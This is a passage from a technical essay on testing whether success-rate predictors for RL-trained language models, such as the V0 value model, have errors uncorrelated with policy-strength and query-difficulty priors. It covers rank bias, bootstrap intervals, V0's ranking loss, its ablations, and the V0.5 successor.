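In the example with two policies and two queries, D(x) has a variance of only 0.0025. Estimating it from ten separate attempts adds a noise variance of about 0.025. This noise multiplies the correlation between the constant prediction's errors and the difficulty prior by 0.30, shrinking it from −0.20 to about −0.06. Detecting the smaller correlation takes roughly eleven times as many rows of test data.

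Noise also makes a regression on both priors less reliable for showing which one a predictor neglects. If strong policies tend to receive hard queries and D(x) is noisy, the regression attributes part of the effect of difficulty to the context prior.

### How ranking makes an ideal predictor fail

In the earlier example of two equally common policies that solve 90% and 10% of all queries, an ideal predictor had a Spearman correlation of about −0.59 on single attempts. We can derive this number by listing the four possible errors in order. The table gives ranks as positions between 0 and 1, and tied errors each get the midpoint of the range they occupy.

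| Policy and outcome | Share of all attempts | Error | Rank of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, success | 5% | −0.9 | 0.025 |
| Strong, success | 45% | −0.1 | 0.275 |
| Weak, failure | 45% | +0.1 | 0.725 |
| Strong, failure | 5% | +0.9 | 0.975 |

Each policy's errors average zero, so the Pearson correlation is 0. But the strong policy's average rank is 0.9 × 0.275 + 0.1 × 0.975 = 0.345, and the weak policy's is 0.655. In ranks, the step from +0.1 to +0.9 is no bigger than the step from −0.1 to +0.1, so the rare large errors no longer balance the common small ones.

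The context priors have ranks of 0.25 and 0.75. The covariance of the ranks is therefore (0.345 − 0.5) × 0.25 = −0.039. Dividing this by the standard deviations, 0.25 for the priors' ranks and 0.261 for the errors' ranks, gives a rank correlation of −0.59.

When each outcome averages ten attempts, there are more possible errors, so the average rank is easier to compute by comparing errors in pairs. A is the chance that a random error from the strong policy is larger than a random error from the weak policy, counting a tie as half. The strong policy's average rank is then 0.25 + A/2, because half of the errors it is ranked against are its own and half are the weak policy's. With single attempts, the strong policy has the smaller error only when it succeeds and the weak policy fails, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So A is 0.19, and the average rank is again 0.345.

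With ten attempts each, the strong policy's error is larger when its lead is less than eight successes, which happens with probability 0.323. The two errors tie when the lead is exactly eight, which happens with probability 0.285. A is therefore 0.466, and the average rank is 0.483. The covariance is −0.017 × 0.25 = −0.0043, the standard deviation of the error ranks is 0.274, and the correlation is about −0.06.

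The bias doesn't always have the same sign. The table gives the Spearman correlation for an ideal predictor and other pairs of policies.

| True success rates | Single attempts | Ten attempts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | +0.43 | +0.09 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.59 | −0.06 |

The first row looks absurd because the two policies are almost identical. Outcomes of 0 and 1 contain many ties, and subtracting them from slightly different predictions breaks those ties. After a success, the errors are −0.49 for the stronger policy and −0.51 for the weaker one. After a failure, they are +0.51 and +0.49. The stronger policy's error is only 0.02 higher each time, but that is enough to determine the ranks.

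Pain, Dudbridge and Ronald (2018), in *Are your covariates under control?*, found the same effect in a different setting. Genetics researchers often use regression to remove the influence of a variable such as age from a trait, then convert the residuals to ranks to give them a bell-shaped distribution. In simulations with 10,000 observations each, the residuals had no linear correlation with the variable but almost always kept a rank correlation. Converting the residuals to ranks turned this back into a linear correlation, usually with the opposite sign to the original. The effect grew with the skew of the data and with the number of ties, which is extreme when outcomes can only be 0 or 1. It also appeared in real questionnaire data on paranoia and on the inability to feel pleasure.

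Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they used success rates or binary labels for the check. They measured each success rate over ten attempts, and for some metrics they converted it to 0 or 1 with a threshold at 0.5. Their definition of the error refers to a "ground truth label", which could mean either.

The labels would cause a worse problem than ranking. A policy that solves 90% of attempts almost always gets a label of 1, so a correct prediction of 0.9 is almost always 0.1 too low. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, even the Pearson correlation would be about −0.96, because the labels' average is no longer the value the predictor is meant to predict.

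### Ranking only the prior

The repair is to rank the prior and leave the errors as they are:

$$\text{context residual} = r\big(\hat{y} - y,\ \mathrm{rank}(\mu(C))\big)$$

where r is the Pearson correlation, and similarly for D(x). The rank of a prior is a function of the prior, so the proof that an ideal predictor's errors are uncorrelated with any function of its inputs applies to it. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the result is exactly 0 for single attempts as well as for averages.

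Little is lost by not ranking the errors, because they always lie between −1 and 1 and so can't include extreme outliers.

This version also has a basis in statistics. Shepherd, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Probability-Scale Residuals in HIV/AIDS Research*, describe a residual that Li and Shepherd had introduced for ordered categories, such as stages of a disease. It compares the observed outcome y with an imagined outcome Y*, drawn at random from the distribution that the model predicts:

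$$r(y) = P(Y^* < y) - P(Y^* > y)$$

Suppose the prediction is a success rate ŷ for a single attempt. After a success, the imagined outcome is lower than the actual one with probability 1 − ŷ and never higher, so the residual is 1 − ŷ. After a failure, the residual is −ŷ. Both equal y − ŷ, the ordinary error with its sign reversed. For a variable without a model, such as the list of context priors, the imagined outcome is a random draw from the same list, and the residual is a linear function of the rank.

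Shepherd and colleagues correlate residuals of this kind to extend Spearman correlation to data that a model has already adjusted. Applied to single attempts and a prior, their method gives the repaired correlation with the opposite sign. Unlike ordinary Spearman correlation, it compares each outcome with its own predicted distribution and doesn't rank the errors of different policies against one another. Dupont, Horner and colleagues (2025) provide R software for computing these residuals and their correlations.

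### How uncertain the correlation is

A test set can have many rows but few policies. In the stricter setup of *V0*, the roughly 49,000 rows per architecture come from only about 247 checkpoints, with 200 rows each. If the rows were independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 1/√49,000, or 0.0045.

An ideal predictor's errors are independent in this way, because they come only from luck. A real predictor may overrate one policy on most queries and underrate another, for reasons unrelated to their average success. Suppose these offsets have a standard deviation of 0.1, and all the errors together have one of 0.45, as they might with single attempts. The offsets then account for about 5% of the errors' variance. That seems negligible, but 200 rows share each offset, which multiplies the standard error of the context correlation by

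$$\sqrt{1 + 199 \times 0.05} \approx 3.3$$

The standard error is therefore about 0.015. Its ratio to the naive figure is even higher when each outcome is the average of ten attempts, because averaging reduces the effect of luck and the offsets then account for more of the variance.

A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for this. For the context prior, we draw policies at random with replacement until we have as many as in the original data, keeping all the rows of each one, and recompute the correlation. We repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as an approximate 95% interval for the correlation. For the difficulty prior, we draw whole queries instead, since a predictor can misjudge a query in the same way for every policy.

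Even whole checkpoints may be too small a unit to resample. Neighbouring checkpoints in the same training run are nearly the same model, so a predictor probably makes similar mistakes on them. It's better to resample long blocks of consecutive checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues took their checkpoints from three architectures, and resampling them can't show how much the result would differ for a fourth.

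The check passes when the correlation is not significantly different from zero, but that may only mean that the data set is small. We therefore need to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest correlation we would consider unimportant, before looking at the results. We can claim that the correlation is near zero only if its whole confidence interval lies inside the margin.

One way to choose the margin is by how much the best linear correction could reduce the errors' variance. A margin of 0.1 allows a possible reduction of 1%. With a standard error of 0.015, the interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the estimate, so the *V0* data could show that the correlation is within this margin. With 20 policies and the same assumptions, the standard error would be about 0.05 and the interval would extend 0.10 on either side, so even an estimate of exactly zero would not show this.

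The 1% saving can matter more than it sounds, because much of the error is due to chance, which no predictor can remove. In the example with two policies and two queries, the rule that outputs μ(C) has a Brier score of 0.21, of which only 0.025 is avoidable. Saving 1% of the total would remove about 8% of the avoidable part.

### Patterns that a correlation misses

Suppose three equally common policies solve 20%, 50% and 80% of queries, and a predictor gives each policy a single number.

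| Policy | Context prior | Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The predictor is wrong about every policy, but the covariance of its errors with the context prior is exactly zero because the average errors form a U shape with no overall slope. These errors raise the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Replacing the prior with its ranks doesn't help, since the middle policy keeps its middle position.

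A stronger condition than zero correlation is zero average error at every value of the prior. This rules out the U shape and is equivalent to zero covariance between the error and every function of the prior. An ideal predictor satisfies it if its inputs determine the prior.

Independence is stronger still, because it requires errors to have the same distribution at every value of the prior. Even an ideal predictor's errors are not independent of the prior in the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, so independence would be the wrong condition to test for.

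Shepherd and colleagues give a real example of a U-shaped mistake, which appears as an inverted U under their sign convention. They modelled the severity of cervical lesions in 145 women with HIV in Zambia, using age and the count of a type of immune cell. The model assumed a linear effect of age, and a plot of the residuals against age showed that it overestimated severity for both the youngest and the oldest women. For a 23-year-old whose cervical cells were only slightly abnormal, the residual was −0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding the square of age changed that residual to −0.11 and removed the curve from the plot. The researchers warn that their correlation tests have little power when a relationship rises and then falls.

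The easiest way to look for such patterns is to sort the policies by context prior, divide them into perhaps ten bins, and compute the average error in each. The same method works for the difficulty prior, with queries in place of policies. The cluster bootstrap gives the intervals. With 25 policies in a bin, offsets with a standard deviation of 0.1 alone give the average a standard error of about 0.02. Among ten independent 95% intervals, at least one will exclude zero by chance about 40% of the time, so a single bin whose interval excludes zero is weak evidence unless the intervals are widened to account for this.

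We can also sort by both priors at once and compute the average error in each cell of a grid. In the example with two policies and two queries, this exposes the additive rule's errors, which average −0.15 or +0.15 in every cell. Real grids reveal less because each cell contains many different policies and queries, so the grid shows only the part of the interaction that can be predicted from the two averages.

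### Fitting a correction to held-out errors

Bins become impractical with more than two or three quantities. Kim and colleagues search for corrections that improve a predictor, and the same search can serve as a more general test. We fit the correction on one part of the test data, using the priors and any other facts known in advance, and apply it to the rest. If the squared error there falls by more than chance would explain, the original predictor had an avoidable flaw.

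The two parts should share no policies or queries. Otherwise the correction can memorize how the predictor misjudged a particular query and appear to have found a general pattern. It could also infer the tested outcome from a leave-one-out prior.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) applies this method to world models, which predict how an environment will change after a given action. The models predicted numerical features of the next image in three simulated tasks. Two tasks involved moving a robot through a maze, and the third, PushT, involved pushing a block. Each maze task used two image encoders and PushT used one, making five combinations. For each combination, the researchers trained a linear model and a small neural network to predict the world model's errors from its inputs, and scored these corrections on separate episodes. They decided in advance to treat improvements below 1%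 as negligible, and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole episodes.

None of the five combinations had a correction above the margin. The corrections made the squared error 0.002 to 0.019% worse, and every upper bound on the improvement was below 0.02%. To check that the procedure was sensitive enough to find a flaw, the researchers added artificial errors that a perfect correction would have reduced by 0.50%, 0.99% and 1.96%. Their procedure achieved reductions of 0.42%, 0.82% and 1.62%, so it would have detected a flaw of the size they cared about. It could still have missed a pattern too complicated for the network to learn.

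The predictor passed the test on data that resembled its training data. But on a later block of PushT data, in which the simulator's states occurred with different frequencies, a correction removed 18.92% of the squared error.

An ideal predictor would not fail just because some inputs became more or less common, since the average outcome for a given input would stay the same. *Counterfactual World Models* proves this for squared error. The large correction therefore means either that the predictor was inaccurate on inputs that had been rare in training, or that its inputs omitted something whose distribution had changed. The same could happen to a predictor of policies' success when it is applied to stronger policies than before, so passing the test on today's policies does not guarantee that it will pass on next year's.

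*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies a related test, which tries to predict the size of the errors instead of their direction. A predictor that outputs ŷ for a single attempt implies that its squared error will average ŷ(1 − ŷ). If a pair has a prediction of 0.8 but a true success rate of 0.6, the implied average is 0.16, while the actual average is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. A regression trained on past squared errors could reveal this gap. The paper proves that whenever such a regression beats the predictor's own estimate, the predictor violates multicalibration, and that a violation can be used to build a better estimate of the loss. In the paper's experiments, the regression's advantage grew with the predictor's multicalibration error.

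The test has a blind spot at 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whether the policy succeeds or fails. A constant prediction of 0.5 therefore passes perfectly, even though its errors in the example with two policies and two queries have a correlation of −0.78 with the context prior. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots. Predicting the errors instead of their squares avoids the problem.

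### A recipe

1. Collect outcomes that played no part in training the predictor. Decide in advance how large a correlation would matter.
2. Compute μ(C) and D(x) from other attempts. If there are too few, leave out the tested outcome each time.
3. Subtract each outcome from its prediction, using the success rate itself and never a thresholded label. Report the average error, since a constant offset does not affect the correlations.
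4. Rank each prior, leave the errors unranked, and compute the Pearson correlations.
5. Resample whole policies for the context prior and whole queries for the difficulty prior. Call a correlation near zero only if its interval lies inside the margin.
6. Plot the average error against each prior in bins, then in a grid of both.
7. Train a correction on the errors for some policies and queries, and score it on different policies and different queries. Add a known error to the predictions to confirm that the procedure can find one.

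## The value model for which the test was proposed

Zhang and colleagues built V0 mainly to reduce the computation that reinforcement learning requires. In the kind they study, a language model (the policy) attempts a query, a program checks its answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The size of each change depends on the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a *baseline*, an estimate of the policy's average reward on that query. For example, if the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the policy solves a query 90% of the time, a success has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure has one of −0.9. Without a baseline, training would still change the policy in the same direction on average, but with more random variation.

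Developers usually get the baseline in one of two ways. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, called a *value model*, to predict the reward. This network is often as large as the policy and needs constant retraining because the policy keeps changing. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replaces the value model with the average reward from a group of attempts at the same query, 16 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

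Which queries are wasted in this way depends on the policy. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), changing only the policy moved 32.3% of problems between three groups: never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Raising the limit on answer length from 16K to 64K for one model, gpt-oss-120b, also cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. A useful predictor therefore needs information about the policy, and a record of past attempts is more informative if that policy made them under the same length limit.

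### How V0 reads a policy's record

V0 is a value model that uses the same parameters for every policy, so it needs no retraining when the policy changes. Its context contains 256 of the current policy's past queries with their outcomes. The "0" stands for "state zero", the moment when the policy has received the query but not yet written anything.

V0 has three parts. The first, an embedding model, turns the text of each query into 1,024 numbers. The second, an adapter, converts these numbers into 1,008 features by comparing them with 168 learned vectors and producing six numbers for each vector. Each feature is meant to have a consistent meaning across queries, such as how much arithmetic a query involves. In the main version of V0, the adapter is the only part that Zhang and colleagues trained.

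The last part, called the head, is TabPFN, a network that other researchers had already trained to make predictions from tables. For V0, the table has 256 rows with known outcomes and one row for the new query, whose outcome is missing. TabPFN estimates the missing outcome in a single pass, without training on the table.

This design probably makes the context prior easy to recover. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that some networks of this type in effect take a weighted vote over the known outcomes. If all the rows had equal weight, the vote would give the success rate in the sample, which is an estimate of μ(C). If TabPFN works like this, V0 gets a rough version of the context prior almost automatically, and the adapter's role is to give the right rows more weight.

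### Information from the context and from the query

Zhang and colleagues' account of shortcuts starts from information theory. The *entropy* of an outcome, H(Y), measures how uncertain it is. For an outcome that is 1 with probability p, the entropy in bits is

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. *Mutual information*, written I, is the average reduction in entropy from learning something else. The information that the query X and the context C give about the outcome Y splits into two parts:

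$$I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X \mid C)$$

The first part is what the context reveals by itself, and the second is what the query adds once the context is known.

In the example with two policies and two queries, half of all attempts succeed, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. Given the policy, the success rate is 0.3 or 0.7, and the entropy is 0.881 bits in either case. Knowing the query as well lowers the average entropy to 0.790 bits. The context provides 0.119 bits and the query another 0.091.

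Zhang and colleagues call the first part the "context shortcut" and prove that it is positive whenever policies differ in their success rates. The proof relies on the entropy curve bulging upwards, so that its average height at 0.3 and 0.7 is below its height at 0.5. V0 is trained with a *cross-entropy* loss, which is the average of −log of the probability the model assigned to what happened. The lowest cross-entropy a model can reach with some set of information is the entropy that remains given that information. A model can therefore reduce its loss from 1 bit to 0.881 bits by using the context alone.

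The theorem shows that a shortcut exists, but not that training will stop there. The same argument shows that if some queries are easier than others, a model could lower its loss using the query alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, will fit the context prior first because it is simpler. That is plausible, but they don't prove it.

The theorem might not apply to V0's training labels. Zhang and colleagues assume that successes and failures are balanced overall but not within each policy. If they balanced the training queries separately for each checkpoint, as seems likely, the context alone gives no information about a label, so I(Y; C) is zero. Some of the shortcut would still remain, because V0 also trains on success rates over ten attempts. For example, the queries that count as successes might have an average rate of 0.95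 for a strong policy and 0.75 for a weak one.

### The ranking loss

To counter the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues added a loss that compares two queries attempted by the same policy. V0 gives each query a score s, which the logistic curve σ turns into a probability. If the policy solved query x_i and failed query x_j, the *pairwise ranking loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x_i, C) - s(x_j, C)\big)\big]$$

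This loss is small when the solved query has a much higher score than the failed one. A second theorem shows that adding any amount b(C) to all the scores for one context leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged, since b(C) cancels in the subtraction. A model that has learned only how strong the policy is gives both queries the same score, so that knowledge does not lower its loss.

But for the same reason, the ranking loss can't correct a wrong estimate of a policy's strength. In the example with two policies, we can add 1 to both of the ideal predictor's scores for the weak policy and subtract 1 from both of its scores for the strong policy. The predictions for the weak policy then rise from 0.5 and 0.1 to about 0.73 and 0.23, and those for the strong policy fall from 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.36 and 0.60. The errors now have a Pearson correlation of −0.98 with the context prior, but the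 ranking loss is unchanged.

The cross-entropy term has to make this correction. V0's full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + 0.75\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a score is ŷ − y. If b is added to every score for one context, the derivative of the full loss with respect to b is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = 0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times \big(\text{average error for that context}\big)$$

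This is zero only when the average error for the context is zero. If that is true of every context, the errors have no covariance with the context prior. So when the context residual goes to zero, the cross-entropy term is responsible, which is the term that Zhang and colleagues say causes the shortcut. They say the two correlations "empirically validate the Shift-Invariance property" of the ranking loss, but that property holds algebraically and doesn't imply that either correlation will be zero.

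The ranking loss could even push the query residual away from zero. It needs pairs with opposite labels. Because outcomes are averaged over ten attempts, these labels presumably come from the 0.5 threshold that Zhang and colleagues use elsewhere. Suppose a policy's true success rates on two queries are 0.7 and 0.3. If the labels differ after ten attempts at each query, the first query is almost always the one labelled a success. The ranking loss then rewards a bigger gap between the scores than the true rates justify. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the full loss is lowest when the predictions are about 0.76 and 0.24. If the first query is also the easier one for most policies, the errors will rise with D(x).

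### How well V0 predicts

Zhang and colleagues trained three language models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems and took checkpoints from them. In one set-up, the test queries could appear in V0's training data, paired with other checkpoints. The stricter set-up used only test queries that were absent from that data.

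The table compares V0 with a conventional value model like those used in PPO. Within-context AUC measures how often a query that a given policy solved gets a higher prediction than one the same policy failed.

| | DeepSeek 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-context AUC, queries possibly seen: V0 | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Within-context AUC, queries possibly seen: conventional model | 0.840 | 0.898 | 0.830 |
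| Within-context AUC, new queries: V0 | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Within-context AUC, new queries: conventional model | 0.560 | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Mean squared error, new queries: V0 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.165 |
| Mean squared error, new queries: conventional model | 0.267 | 0.474 | 0.583 |

The scores in the first set-up depend heavily on memory of earlier results. A rule that repeats a query's result from the previous pass through the training data reached 0.835, 0.860 and 0.728. The scores of about 0.7 on new queries are better evidence that V0 can predict a query's result from its text and the policy's record.

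The conventional model is a very weak baseline in the stricter set-up. Its mean squared error was above 0.25 on all three architectures, while always predicting 0.5 can't give an error above 0.25, because no outcome is more than 0.5 away. V0's error is clearly below 0.25. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the error of a rule that outputs μ(C), so the table doesn't show how much of V0's accuracy comes from the context prior.

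An experiment that varies the context length helps show which predictions are easy for V0. The next table reports *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often V0 correctly predicts which of two checkpoints did better on the same query. A rule that outputs μ(C) can score well on this measure.

| Past outcomes in the context | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-context AUC | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
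| Pairwise accuracy | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.856 |

With 32 outcomes, V0 can compare policies fairly well but can barely predict which queries a given policy will solve. Thirty-two outcomes are enough to roughly estimate a policy's average outcome, but not to identify which kinds of query it fails. TabPFN probably also has no prior information about what a hard mathematics problem looks like, so it has to infer even general difficulty from the outcomes in the table.

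V0 proved useful in training despite its limits. Zhang and colleagues used its predictions to decide how many attempts, B, to spend on each query. For a predicted success rate p, they valued B attempts at

$$B(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^{B-1}\big]$$

This is the expected number of failures, counting groups in which every attempt fails as zero. For 16 attempts it is about 8 when p is 0.5, 0.8 when p is 0.95, and 2.2 when p is 0.01, so the attempts go mainly to queries that the policy sometimes solves. The formula needs the success rate itself, not just a ranking of the queries, which is another reason to keep the cross-entropy term.

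The resulting policy scored 50.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. The fairer baseline, which uses the same formula with success rates from the previous pass through the data, scored 44.6%. V0 scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than this baseline on three other benchmarks and half a point lower on MATH 500.

### The plots of the two correlations

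The published evidence for the diagnostic itself is two plots that track the context residual and the query residual during training. Both correlations moved towards zero when Zhang and colleagues kept TabPFN frozen, but did not settle at zero when they also trained TabPFN. Neither the caption nor the text gives any values, a threshold for "near zero", or the architecture and test set used for the plots.

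Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure in the second plot to overfitting, meaning that the model learned patterns in its training data that didn't hold for other data. This explanation is reasonable and suggests that the check can detect overfitting. But the failure isn't evidence of a shortcut, because a predictor that had fallen back on μ(C) would have a context residual of about zero, at least with Pearson correlation.

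The plots also make the wrong comparison for testing the shortcut theory. In that theory, cross-entropy encourages the shortcut and the ranking loss removes it, so the obvious test is to train V0 with and without the ranking loss and compare the correlations. The published plots instead differ in whether TabPFN was trained, so even a perfect result would be little evidence about whether the ranking loss removes the shortcut.

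### What the ablations say about shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues varied the loss in their *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. They report accuracy for these experiments, but not the two correlations.

| Version of V0 | Within-context AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses, TabPFN frozen | 0.705 | 0.839 |
| Both losses, TabPFN trained | 0.594 | 0.822 |
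| Cross-entropy alone | 0.686 | 0.783 |
| Ranking within contexts alone | 0.578 | 0.611 |
| Ranking within and across contexts | 0.621 | 0.848 |

The AUC in the third row is 0.686, whereas it would be close to 0.5 if cross-entropy had led V0 to rely on the context alone. Adding the ranking loss raises the AUC by only 0.019, and this difference could be partly due to chance, since the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Training with the ranking loss alone gives the lowest AUC of the five, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting as well.

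The pairwise accuracies are even harder to reconcile with the shortcut explanation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model relying only on the context would have high pairwise accuracy and an AUC of 0.5, so removing such a shortcut should improve the AUC much more than the pairwise accuracy. But adding the ranking loss raised pairwise accuracy by 0.056, about three times the gain in AUC. The model trained with cross-entropy alone seems to have been relatively weak at comparing policies, as we would expect if balancing each checkpoint's training data had removed most of the benefit of learning how strong each checkpoint was.

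The comparison of adapters gives better evidence of shortcuts. One alternative, which Zhang and colleagues call "MultiScale", had the highest pairwise accuracy of any version, 0.861, but an AUC of only 0.589. Its performance on validation data peaked after five training steps, compared with 39 for the adapter they chose. Training TabPFN lowered the AUC by 0.111 but the pairwise accuracy by only 0.017. In both cases, the predictor could still compare policies but was much worse at judging queries. The worry about shortcuts is therefore reasonable, but in these experiments the problem appears with models that overfit, and the choice of loss matters less than the theory suggests.

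### Checking predictions against fresh attempts

V0's successor, V0.5, appeared in March 2026. It combines each of V0's predictions with the results of a few new attempts by the policy. Zhang and colleagues first retrained V0 on about 424,000 examples from a wider range of models, then used it to help train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

The best weight for the attempts depends on V0's bias on the query, which nobody knows, so V0.5 estimates it from the disagreement. If V0 predicts a success rate of p and k attempts have an average success rate of m, the estimate is

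$$\widehat{\text{bias}}^2 = \max\Big(0,\ (m-p)^2 - \frac{1}{4k}\Big)$$

The original formula uses rewards of −1 and +1 instead of success rates. The term 1/(4k) is the largest variance that the average of k attempts can have from chance alone. If V0's prediction differs from the average of four attempts by at most 0.25, V0.5 attributes the difference to chance and uses the prediction unchanged as the baseline. If the difference is larger, V0.5 moves the baseline towards the average.

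The table shows the result when V0 predicts 0.9.

| Successes in four attempts | Weight on the attempts | Baseline, as a success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

When there is a conflict, V0.5 can also add two more attempts and repeat the calculation, up to a total of 16 attempts. It stops early if fewer than a quarter of the queries in the batch still need more attempts.

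Four is the smallest number of attempts for which one extra success or failure can't move the average by more than the allowed disagreement. When the number of attempts was fixed, training failed to converge with one or two, but four or eight were enough to beat GRPO with 16. The full method was tested on six mathematics benchmarks and improved on GRPO by more than 10% on some of them.

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) describes a tradeoff that is useful for understanding the change from V0 to V0.5. Methods that choose queries from a forecast alone avoid running attempts but risk acting on a wrong prediction, while methods that always run a full group make many unnecessary attempts. The best number of attempts is usually between these extremes and depends on the first results.

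V0.5's comparison can miss a consistent bias, so it can't replace residual orthogonality. Suppose V0 predicts a success rate of 0.7 for every query, but the policy's true rate is always 0.5. With four attempts per query, V0.5 accepts the prediction if two or three succeed, which happens 62.5% of the time. Pooling the errors over 500 such queries would make the bias obvious, because the average error would be about 0.2 with a standard error of only 0.011.

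V0.5 produces all the data needed for the test, since every query comes with a prediction and fresh outcomes. The test should use only the first four attempts at each query, because their outcomes determine whether there are more. Zhang and colleagues report neither the context residual nor the query residual for V0.5.

### Later work

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted Zhang and colleagues' paper on V0 as a poster in 2026, but no one appears to have published a replication or later use of the two-correlation check. Some related papers are relevant to the check's assumptions.

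Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, cite V0 but note that it works only before an answer begins. Their own value model is a language model that reasons about a partly written answer and then estimates the chance of success. Its prompt includes the policy's size and average success rate (for example, 0.29). They found that this information consistently improved results, and that even GPT-5 predicted poorly without enough knowledge of the policy. This supports treating the context prior as a proper input to a predictor.

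Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, use a different kind of context, the same policy's other attempts at the same query. The average success of those attempts reflects the policy, the query and their interaction, so it is a much stronger prior than μ(C) or D(x). A residual check on such a predictor should include it. Manvi and colleagues leave the attempt being judged out of the context. They show that a model given that attempt and its reward reached zero training loss but learned nothing useful about which parts of an answer mattered.

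*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses prediction errors to find individual queries worth inspecting. It predicts how hard programming tasks will be for AI agents, then subtracts each prediction from the task's actual difficulty. One task was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted and had already been flagged for leaving out necessary information. Another was 0.56 easier than predicted and had been discussed as a possible case of contamination, where a model has seen the task during training. Two examples can't show how reliable the method is, but they illustrate that a large error can sometimes point to a fault in the query or the outcome rather than in the predictor.

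## Measuring what a predictor knows beyond the priors

The context and query residuals can both be zero for the additive rule, so they can't show whether a predictor captures any of the interaction. Four other measures help test this. Zhang and colleagues used two of them for V0: *within-context AUC*, which compares two queries for the same policy, and *pairwise accuracy*, which compares two policies on the same query. The *gain over the priors* compares the predictor's Brier score with that of a *prior-only predictor*, a rule built from μ(C), D(x) or both. The *interaction correlation* compares predictions with outcomes after subtracting the row and column averages from both.

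The table shows all four measures for the example with two policies and two queries. The AUCs, pairwise accuracy and Brier scores are calculated assuming single attempts, while the interaction correlation is calculated from the true success rates.

| Predictor | Within-context AUC, weak policy | Within-context AUC, strong policy | Pairwise accuracy | Brier gain over the additive rule | Interaction correlation |
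|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.0425 | none |
| μ(C) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.0025 | none |
| D(x) | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.0400 | none |
| μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0 | none |
| Interaction reversed | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.0675 | −1 |
| True rates | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.82 | +0.0225 | +1 |

"None" means that the predictions contain no interaction, so there is nothing to correlate.

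### Two queries, one policy

To compute the weak policy's within-context AUC, we draw one of its successes and one of its failures at random. Since 5/6 of the successes are on query A and 9/14 of the failures are on query B, the chance of drawing a success on A and a failure on B is 0.536. The chance that both are on the same query is 0.405, and such a tie counts as half. A predictor that ranks A above B therefore scores 0.536 + 0.405/2, about 0.74. The additive rule also ranks A above B for the strong policy, which is the wrong order, and scores 0.38. Even the true rates score only 0.62 for the strong policy, because its success rates on the two queries are fairly close and many of the comparisons depend on luck.

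An ordinary AUC, computed over all the attempts at once, would not reveal that a predictor ignores the query and predicts only μ(C). Such a predictor scores 0.70, not far below the 0.775 that the true rates achieve, because a randomly chosen success probably came from the strong policy. Within-context AUC removes this advantage, so the same predictor scores exactly 0.5.

Within-context AUC can't detect a predictor that ignores the policy. In the table, D(x) has the same within-context AUCs as the additive rule. If the same queries were hard for every policy, D(x) would do as well as the true rates. A high score shows that the predictor has some information about queries, but that could be just which ones are hard for every policy.

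Zhang and colleagues included one rough baseline of this kind for V0, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that scored each query without any information about the policy. In the set-up where V0 could have seen the test queries, the reward model's within-context AUCs for the three architectures were 0.539, 0.629 and 0.693. They don't report its results on new queries, where V0 scored about 0.7, so it's unclear how much of V0's performance there was specific to the policy.

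Like V0's ranking loss, within-context AUC also ignores any offset that applies to all of one policy's predictions.

### Two policies, one query

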